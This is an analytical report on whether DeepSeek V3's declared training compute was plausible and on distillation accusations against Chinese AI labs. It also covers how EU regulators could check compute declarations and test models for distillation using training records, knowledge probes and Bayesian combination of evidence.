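DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.1% on GPQA and 75.9% on MMLU-Pro, which put it close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 then roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which scored higher on only six of the eleven benchmarks DeepSeek reported for both. According to Epoch AI, people doubted V3's declared compute partly because Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much and scored much lower.

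Inferring V3's training compute from its benchmark score would have given a very large estimate. Llama 3.1-70B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 45% on GPQA Diamond. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a model with V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP should score about 40%. V3 scored about 59%, a compute excess of about 36-fold. That implies 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than any model known at the time had used.

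DeepSeek V3's training can't have used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek published the model's weights, so anyone can confirm how many parameters are active. To reach that total, DeepSeek would have had to train those parameters on about 530 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion, and no known run had used nearly that many.

R1 would have been flagged as well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and 4 × 10^25 for o1, a tenfold gap between models with similar scores. But the o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

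### Did DeepSeek have more chips than it said?

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, but industry analysts thought the company had many more chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that it had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, shared with the trading firm High-Flyer, and that total spending on servers was about $1.6 billion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. He corrected this in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that the reports described 50,000 chips of the same generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and weaker H20s. A US congressional report in April 2025 alleged that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors, according to Calcalistech, an Israeli news site.

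A fleet of this size would have made a hidden run feasible. Epoch AI calculated that V3's chips averaged 23% of their top speed. At that rate, 20,000 H800s could have performed 6.3 times V3's declared compute in about 35 days.

But owning the chips doesn't show that DeepSeek used them on V3. Amodei points out that AI companies need most of their chips for research and for models they haven't released. He also notes that US export controls had always barred the sale of H100s to China, so any that DeepSeek owned must have been smuggled. DeepSeek therefore had a reason to keep quiet about H100s regardless of how much compute V3 used. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

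### The case for ordinary progress

Epoch AI found the declared run entirely plausible for a model with V3's design. The chips ran so slowly that the opposite question arose, why training had taken so much chip time. The cause was probably the traffic between chips that a mixture of experts needs. If all of it had gone over the slower network between servers, just delivering the tokens to their experts would have taken more than 11 days of a 55-day run. The return trip and the backward pass would have multiplied this several times. DeepSeek overlapped communication with calculation and arranged for neighbouring experts to work on the same tokens, but the chips still spent a lot of time waiting.

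The reported chip-hours also limit how much compute DeepSeek could have left out. Even if the chips had run at top speed throughout, 2.664 million chip-hours would yield 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 4.4 times the declared figure. To leave out more than that, DeepSeek would have had to misreport its chip-hours as well as its token count.

Epoch AI attributed the gap between V3 and Llama 3 70B to architectural improvements that Llama lacked and probably to better data. It concluded that there was "no evidence" of under-reported costs.

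Amodei reached a similar view by comparing training costs. He guessed that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less to train. He also judged V3 to be about a factor of 2 behind those models, so a cost up to eight times lower would have been normal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and V3's $5.6 million would fit the trend if that figure was no more than about $45 million.

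Amodei had an interest in V3 looking unremarkable, since he runs a competitor and was arguing that V3 gave no reason to relax export controls on chips. He also took DeepSeek's figures at face value, though he notes that outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of tokens. His argument therefore shows that the declared cost was believable, not that it was true.

The excess of 36 shrinks in much the same way. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1-70B, so drift at Amodei's rate accounts for a factor of 1.8. V3's mixture-of-experts design accounts for an estimated factor of 12, extrapolated from smaller models. Dividing by both leaves 1.7. This probably overcorrects, because some of the drift comes from developers adopting such designs, but dividing by the design factor alone still leaves only 3.

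### Did DeepSeek learn from OpenAI's models?

Shortly after R1's launch, OpenAI and Microsoft accused DeepSeek of training it on data taken from their models (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users and alleged that DeepSeek had got around this. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China released a report on DeepSeek (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*). The report, quoted by Calcalistech, cites OpenAI's testimony that DeepSeek employees "circumvented guardrails" to extract reasoning outputs. In February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a memo alleging that DeepSeek had used third-party routers to disguise its requests.

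DeepSeek's researchers responded in documents released with the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. They said R1's success had not depended on training on rivals' output, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. This doesn't rule out that they used some of that output, so both sides could be right.

Neither side's account explains why V3 scored so well. Its base model beat Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU-Pro with less than a tenth of the compute, before DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on anyone's answers. Reasoning outputs taken from o1 could have helped R1, but R1-Zero reached 71% on the AIME mathematics exam through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and doesn't need text from a teacher model. If DeepSeek reported that run accurately, a teacher may have saved the company time but wasn't essential.

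### The traffic that Anthropic counted

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In a June letter to US senators, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that ran from April to June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* puts that campaign's total at 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts.

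Anthropic counted exchanges, but the amount of training text matters more. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's OLMo 3, guessed in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The last column applies his guess to all four companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, on Lambert's guess |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
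| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion |

The largest figure is only 5% of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Training on this data would barely change a developer's declared compute.

Lambert thought DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect on its next model, while the Moonshot and MiniMax volumes could meaningfully improve post-training. He may have slightly underestimated the effect of DeepSeek's share. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model, and the top of DeepSeek's token range is close to that. But DeepSeek used many of its requests to have Claude grade answers or rewrite politically sensitive ones, and it already had a strong reasoning model of its own.

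Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent their requests in coordinated waves, and Anthropic used the metadata to trace them to individual researchers. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so Anthropic had no scores to examine. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

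Outsiders can't inspect these logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. It also supports export controls, and it argued that observers had mistaken the Chinese companies' rapid progress for proof that the controls don't work. According to Anthropic, the scores were real, but people were wrong about where they came from.

### The US advisory and the replies

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

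The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. This objection doesn't imply that V3's training took more chip-hours than DeepSeek declared. The missing cost could also be small. At $60 per million tokens, the price of o1's output in January 2025, 3.8 billion tokens would cost about $230,000. DeepSeek would have had to buy 93 billion tokens at that price to double the declared cost.

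The advisory's list of teachers for V3 and R1 includes Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, which all came out after January 2025 and so could have contributed only to later versions that kept the V3 and R1 names. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, came out early enough to have contributed to the original models. The agencies also stated that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to train its Kimi K3 model, but in *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that Fable 5 came too late to have had any likely impact on K3.

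Chinese officials had already answered the general charge at meetings in Chengdu in July, where they told the US Commerce Department that distillation is a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted in a Reuters investigation (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). Later that month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026)).

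At least one Western case supports the ministry's position. The American company Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently but used synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so others can legally learn from it, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors.

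For the November investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Some researchers described it openly. In November 2024, before R1 existed, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers published a paper on using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training material for smaller Qwen models.

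### How much does distillation explain?

People who agree that distillation happened still disagree about its importance. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic takes a middle position, saying the advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

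Independent estimates are mostly lower than Washington's. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the resulting student models reached their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute than other models needed, and their MATH scores with orders of magnitude less. The savings also depend on the student's size. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, while its 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored only 33.8%.

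If distillation reduced a model's training compute by a factor of three to five, and the model otherwise matched the baseline, it would stay under a flag limit of 6.3. The same model could be far above that limit if judged on a single benchmark such as MATH.

Lambert is more sceptical in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). He argues that data from leading models gives a developer a very efficient start on reasoning, but that Chinese laboratories wouldn't slow down much without it. He thinks the benefit of distillation is shrinking because distilled answers mostly help early in post-training, and developers now get more of the final performance from large-scale reinforcement learning. He also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so cutting off access to the newest American models might matter less than it seems.

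Lambert builds open models that use synthetic data, so he has a stake in this too. To measure properly how much distillation contributed, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American models' outputs, and only the accused companies can do that.

### Would an open-weight model from 2026 be flagged?

Few recent releases can be tested, because developers rarely publish their compute. One exception is the Swiss model Apertus 1.5, which used about 7 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training. With a flag limit of 6.3 times the reported compute, it would be flagged only if it scored like a typical current model trained with about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is very unlikely, since fully open models still trail other open-weight ones.

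V3 would also pass unnoticed if DeepSeek released it today with the same declaration. Its excess of 36 was measured against a model from July 2024. If the compute needed for a given capability has since fallen three- to sixfold a year, the excess would now be between 0.5 and 2.6.

Ai2's OLMo 3, from late 2025, comes closer to the limit. According to Epoch AI, it beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Because the models are the same size, that is an excess of about 6. Distillation was only part of the reason, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution.

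The teachers' compute is partly on record. Lambert writes that the team used millions of GPU-hours to produce synthetic data, on the Frontier supercomputer and through research credits for Microsoft's cloud. The chips differ from DeepSeek's, but the number of hours is of the same order of magnitude as the total declared for V3's training. If the synthetic data is public, the EU rules would let a developer leave those hours out of its declaration.

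## How can a flag be followed up?

A regulator can ask the developer for its training records, compare them with each other and with information from outside the company, and test the model for signs that it was distilled from another model. The records can expose a careless false declaration, but a developer who falsifies them consistently may not be caught. The published tests for distillation aren't reliable enough to settle a case without other evidence.

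### Which records a regulator can demand

According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, which reproduces the AI Act's rule, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the Commission wants and the deadline. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can also demand access through the model's programming interface or to its source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, starting with the request for documents.

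Providers generally need these documents even for models below 10^25 FLOP, which matters for a model like Heron. According to Erben and colleagues, the documents must include the compute used, the training time, the design of the model and its training process, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Open-source developers below the threshold may be exempt, so they may have less to hand over.

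The regulator should also ask which weights the training started from, since a run of 200 trillion tokens is unlikely to explain Heron's scores. If it suspects distillation, it can ask which models generated the synthetic data and request the invoices for using them.

### Comparing two estimates of the same run

A developer can calculate its training compute with the 6ND formula or from its chip-hours. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilisation Heron's declared 6 × 10^24 FLOP would take 4.2 million chip-hours. The table compares that run with the one implied by Heron's scores. The electricity figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

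| | Declared run | Run implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 200 trillion |
| H100-hours | 4.2 million | 42 million |
| A cluster that could do it | 2,048 chips for 85 days | 16,384 chips for 106 days |
| Electricity | 5.8 gigawatt-hours | 58 gigawatt-hours |

If the developer reported 20 trillion tokens but handed over its true chip records, the two estimates would differ tenfold. Honest estimates differ by at most a factor of 2, according to 2022 work by Sevilla and colleagues that Erben and colleagues cite. This fits the EU's accuracy rule, since two estimates that are each within 30% of the truth can differ by a factor of up to 1.9. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 as evidence of non-compliance.

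Gaps between 2 and 10 are harder to judge, partly because utilisation in language-model training varies from about 20% to 60%. A run of 8.3 million H100-hours comes to 6 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 1.8 × 10^25 at 60%. A developer that achieved 60% could therefore report its chip-hours truthfully, claim 20%, and declare a third of the real compute. The regulator would need utilisation records to detect this. Erben and colleagues suggest accepting cluster-wide averages, because hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips and individual logs would be unwieldy.

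The regulator may also have to ask for the second estimate. Erben and colleagues assume providers would report both, but a law-firm summary, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), says providers may use either method as long as they document it.

The comparison can't detect a developer that understates its tokens and chip-hours by the same factor. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that full assurance would require giving the authority or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

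### Evidence from outside the company

Electricity use gives a third estimate, but only if it was metered. If the developer calculated it from chip-hours, a false chip-hour figure would make the electricity figure false too. A meter for a whole data centre also records electricity used for other work, so it gives only an upper limit for one training run.

Cloud companies are a better source when the developer rents its chips. They already record customers' usage for billing, and the hardware a customer rents can indicate what they used it for. Renting thousands of chips on a fast shared network for three months suggests a large training run. But the records mostly show how much compute was available, and the customer may have used some of it for research. A developer could also split its training between several cloud companies or use its own data centres.

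About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's help to obtain these records. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could instead voluntarily request the records from their cloud companies and submit them as proof of compliance, which would help honest developers clear their names.

Employees may know that a declaration is false even when all the documents agree. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Erben and colleagues also discuss chips that log their own activity for inspectors, but say the necessary technology isn't available yet.

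### Do two models make the same mistakes?

If the records look sound, the regulator can test whether the model learned from a teacher. Li's knowledge probes allow one such test, which needs only the two models' answers. It uses 400 questions from the fifth and sixth tiers of obscurity. Suppose two models both say that Eliot, Maine, was founded in 1843, when the right answer is 1810. Independent models should rarely agree on a wrong year, so repeated agreement suggests a common origin. The score is

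agreement = identical wrong answers / questions that both models answered wrongly

Refusals don't count. For pairs of models from different developers with at least ten shared errors, the median score was 0 and the mean was 0.02. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which probably share the same underlying weights, scored 0.56.

Li treats a score of at least 0.30 as a sign of shared weights if the models also answer many of the same factual questions correctly. The number of questions both get right must be at least 60% of the number that at least one gets right. Scores from 0.10 to 0.30 suggest a looser relationship, such as further training or distillation. Scores below 0.10 are typical of unrelated models.

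Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scored above 0.30 against four models from other developers.

| Compared with | Shared wrong answers | Identical | Agreement | Overlap in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 6 | 0.46 | 30% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 15 | 6 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Qwen-Max | 14 | 5 | 0.36 | 29% |

Li thinks Baidu trained ERNIE on a mixture of other models' outputs. The agreement is too high to be chance, but the samples are tiny. With 6 matches in 12, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%. The four comparisons may also share many questions, in which case they are not independent evidence.

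Shared public data could produce the same result. Llama 3.1-70B scored at least 0.30 against models from xAI, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI. Li thinks developers used it so widely to generate synthetic data that its mistakes spread through many datasets, and he doesn't conclude that all these companies distilled it. Two models can also pick up the same error from a web page. If the answer key is wrong, two models that answer correctly will count as making the same mistake. Reviewers found many faulty questions in Li's first version.

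The test also misses real relationships. Li checked it on six pairs of models with a publicly known connection, four of which had at least ten shared errors. Only one of those four pairs scored above 0.10. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, a further-trained version of Llama 3.1-70B, scored 0.08 when paired with the original. Their overlap in correct answers was more revealing, at 81%. Further training had apparently changed the model's guesses without changing its knowledge.

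A student that learns mainly reasoning from its teacher keeps the factual knowledge, and probably the factual mistakes, from its own pre-training. The test is therefore better suited to detecting whether a developer secretly started from someone else's weights than whether it used a teacher's written reasoning.

### Can the student's weights identify its teacher?

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for investigators who can download the student but only query the possible teachers. For image classifiers, the investigators use the student's weights to create artificial images that the student classifies with confidence. They give these images to the student and each candidate teacher, then pick the teacher whose output probabilities are closest to the student's.

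With 100 images and four candidate teachers, the method picked the right teacher 87% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, compared with 25% for random guessing. On ImageNet, a larger collection, it was right 75% of the time with three candidates. A related method for models that generate pictures from text identified the teachers of all ten students, using 50 or more generated images.

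These figures don't measure the risk of a false accusation, because every student had a teacher among the candidates. If a regulator used the method on a model that had no teacher, the method would still pick one of the candidates.

Shi and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no version of the test on the image generators, with 10 true teacher–student pairs and 20 false ones. With 50 images, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 67% for always answering "no". Based on the reported accuracy and F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms), it correctly identified about 8 of the 10 true pairs and mistook about 3 of the 20 false ones for true pairs. With 100 images, accuracy fell to 80% and false positives rose to about 5, probably because the extra images made it easier to detect the slight resemblance between unrelated models trained for the same task.

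The method also failed when the teacher had little influence. If less than half of the training objective came from matching the teacher, the student could be as close to an unrelated model as to its teacher.

Shi and colleagues haven't tested the method on language models, but they name this as a next step. Their classifier test also needs the teacher's output probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide. For now, the method can't support a finding about Heron.

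### Does a student inherit its teacher's routing?

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested language models in *Leave It to the Experts*, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. They propose that a student inherits some of the teacher's habits in sending different kinds of text to different experts. They treated R1 as a closed model, so they studied a stand-in, a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts that they trained to imitate R1's answers to 280 prompts.

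One study recorded which experts in the teacher's last layer handled each type of prompt and which were active together, then looked for the same patterns in the student. Expert 12 in one model may do the same job as expert 40 in another, so the comparison tried different ways of matching them.

The students were small mixture-of-experts models with 7 billion parameters, trained on nine datasets of code, mathematics, science and puzzles. For each dataset, one student learned from R1 and one did not. The test correctly identified the student that learned from R1 in eight of the nine pairs. The reported accuracy is 94% because it is averaged over four subject areas. When the researchers also built stand-ins for the students, the test was right in all nine pairs.

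Random guessing would get at least eight out of nine right about 2% of the time, so the method probably detects something real. But a regulator wouldn't have a matching copy of Heron trained without a teacher. It would instead need to know how similar unrelated models usually are, and a forced choice between two students doesn't provide a false-positive rate. R1 was the only teacher, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the test can distinguish R1's students from those of another reasoning model.

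Li, Huang and their co-workers criticise older tests of output similarity for producing too many false positives, since models trained on similar data behave alike even without distillation. Their own method may have the same problem when it uses stand-ins. A stand-in learns only from a model's answers, so two models that write alike for any reason could end up with similar stand-ins.

Even a perfect test would not show how the developer got the teacher's text. The developer may have used a public dataset of R1's answers, or web pages that contained them, without ever prompting R1.

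### Combining the evidence

Several uncertain pieces of evidence can still change how likely each explanation is. In a hypothetical example, a regulator tests 1,000 models. Of these, 900 are efficient, meaning the developer declared its compute honestly and used no strong teacher, so any surprising score comes from good methods, good data or chance. Another 80 are distilled and 20 are under-declared.

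| Explanation | Models tested | Chance of a flag | Models flagged | Share of flagged models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 900 | 2% | 18 | 35% |
| Distilled | 80 | 30% | 24 | 46% |
| Under-declared | 20 | 50% | 10 | 19% |

The 2% false-flag rate is roughly what a limit of two standard deviations gives, and the 50% detection rate is between the rates calculated earlier for tenfold under-reporting. A flag raises the probability of under-declaration from 2% to 19%, so four out of five flagged models still have another explanation. A developer can also lower its model's visible scores, so a model without a flag may still be under-declared.

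The regulator then checks how much the flagged model knows compared with other models that reason equally well. For each explanation, it multiplies three numbers:

weight = share of models tested × chance of a flag × chance of this level of knowledge

Each explanation's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the three weights. We assume an under-declared model has a 10% chance of thin knowledge, because it is probably larger or more heavily trained than its developer says. We assume the chance is 70% for a distilled model and 20% for an efficient one.

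| Explanation | Chance of thin knowledge | Probability if knowledge is thin | Chance of rich knowledge | Probability if knowledge is rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 0.2 | 17% | 0.8 | 47% |
| Distilled | 0.7 | 79% | 0.3 | 24% |
| Under-declared | 0.1 | 5% | 0.9 | 29% |

If the model's knowledge is thin, distillation is by far the most likely explanation. If its knowledge is rich, efficiency is the most likely explanation, but the probability of under-declaration also rises to 29%, which is high enough to justify asking for more records.

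The multiplication assumes that, under each explanation, whether a model is flagged is unrelated to how much it knows. That may be wrong for efficient models, because the flagged ones are often small models trained on carefully selected data, which tend to know few obscure facts. If half of the flagged efficient models had thin knowledge, the probability of distillation would be 63% instead of 79%.

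The compute records can change the result much more. Suppose the two compute estimates for the model with rich knowledge differ by more than a factor of 10. If this happens with 0.5% of honest declarations and 10% of false ones, the probability of under-declaration rises from 29% to 89%. If the estimates instead agree, and this happens for 95% of honest developers and 60% of dishonest ones, some of whom falsify both, the probability falls only to 21%.

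For distillation, suppose a test for language models had the same error rates as the yes-or-no test on image generators, correctly identifying 84% of students and misidentifying 13% of other models as students. A positive result would raise the probability of distillation for the model with thin knowledge from 79% to 96%. If the regulator ran the same test on all 1,000 models, using no other evidence, only 36% of the positive results would be correct. Testing one model against many possible teachers also increases the risk of a false match. With ten candidates and independent errors, a model with no teacher would have a 75% chance of at least one.

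### How much the starting assumptions matter

Nobody knows how common distillation and under-declaration are, so the next table varies the starting shares and keeps everything else the same. Each cell gives the probabilities that the model is efficient, distilled or under-declared, in that order.

| Starting shares | After a flag | With thin knowledge | With rich knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 8 / 2 (original example) | 35 / 46 / 19 | 17 / 79 / 5 | 47 / 24 / 29 |
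| 97 / 2 / 1 (both rare) | 64 / 20 / 16 | 45 / 49 / 6 | 71 / 8 / 21 |
| 58 / 40 / 2 (distillation common) | 8 / 85 / 7 | 3 / 96 / 1 | 17 / 66 / 17 |
| 82 / 8 / 10 (under-declaration common) | 18 / 27 / 55 | 13 / 67 / 20 | 20 / 11 / 69 |

For a flagged model with rich knowledge, the probability of under-declaration ranges from 17% to 69% across the rows, although the evidence is the same in each. The third row may be closest to the current market, since Reuters found that distillation had become ordinary industrial practice in China. If so, distillation would be 85% likely given the flag alone, and a test for it would add little information.

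A regulator could improve its starting assumptions by auditing a random sample of models, including ones it hasn't flagged. But in the original example, a sample of 100 would contain only about two under-declared models, and consistent false records could hide those. The regulator would need a separate category for distilled models whose declared compute is also incomplete.
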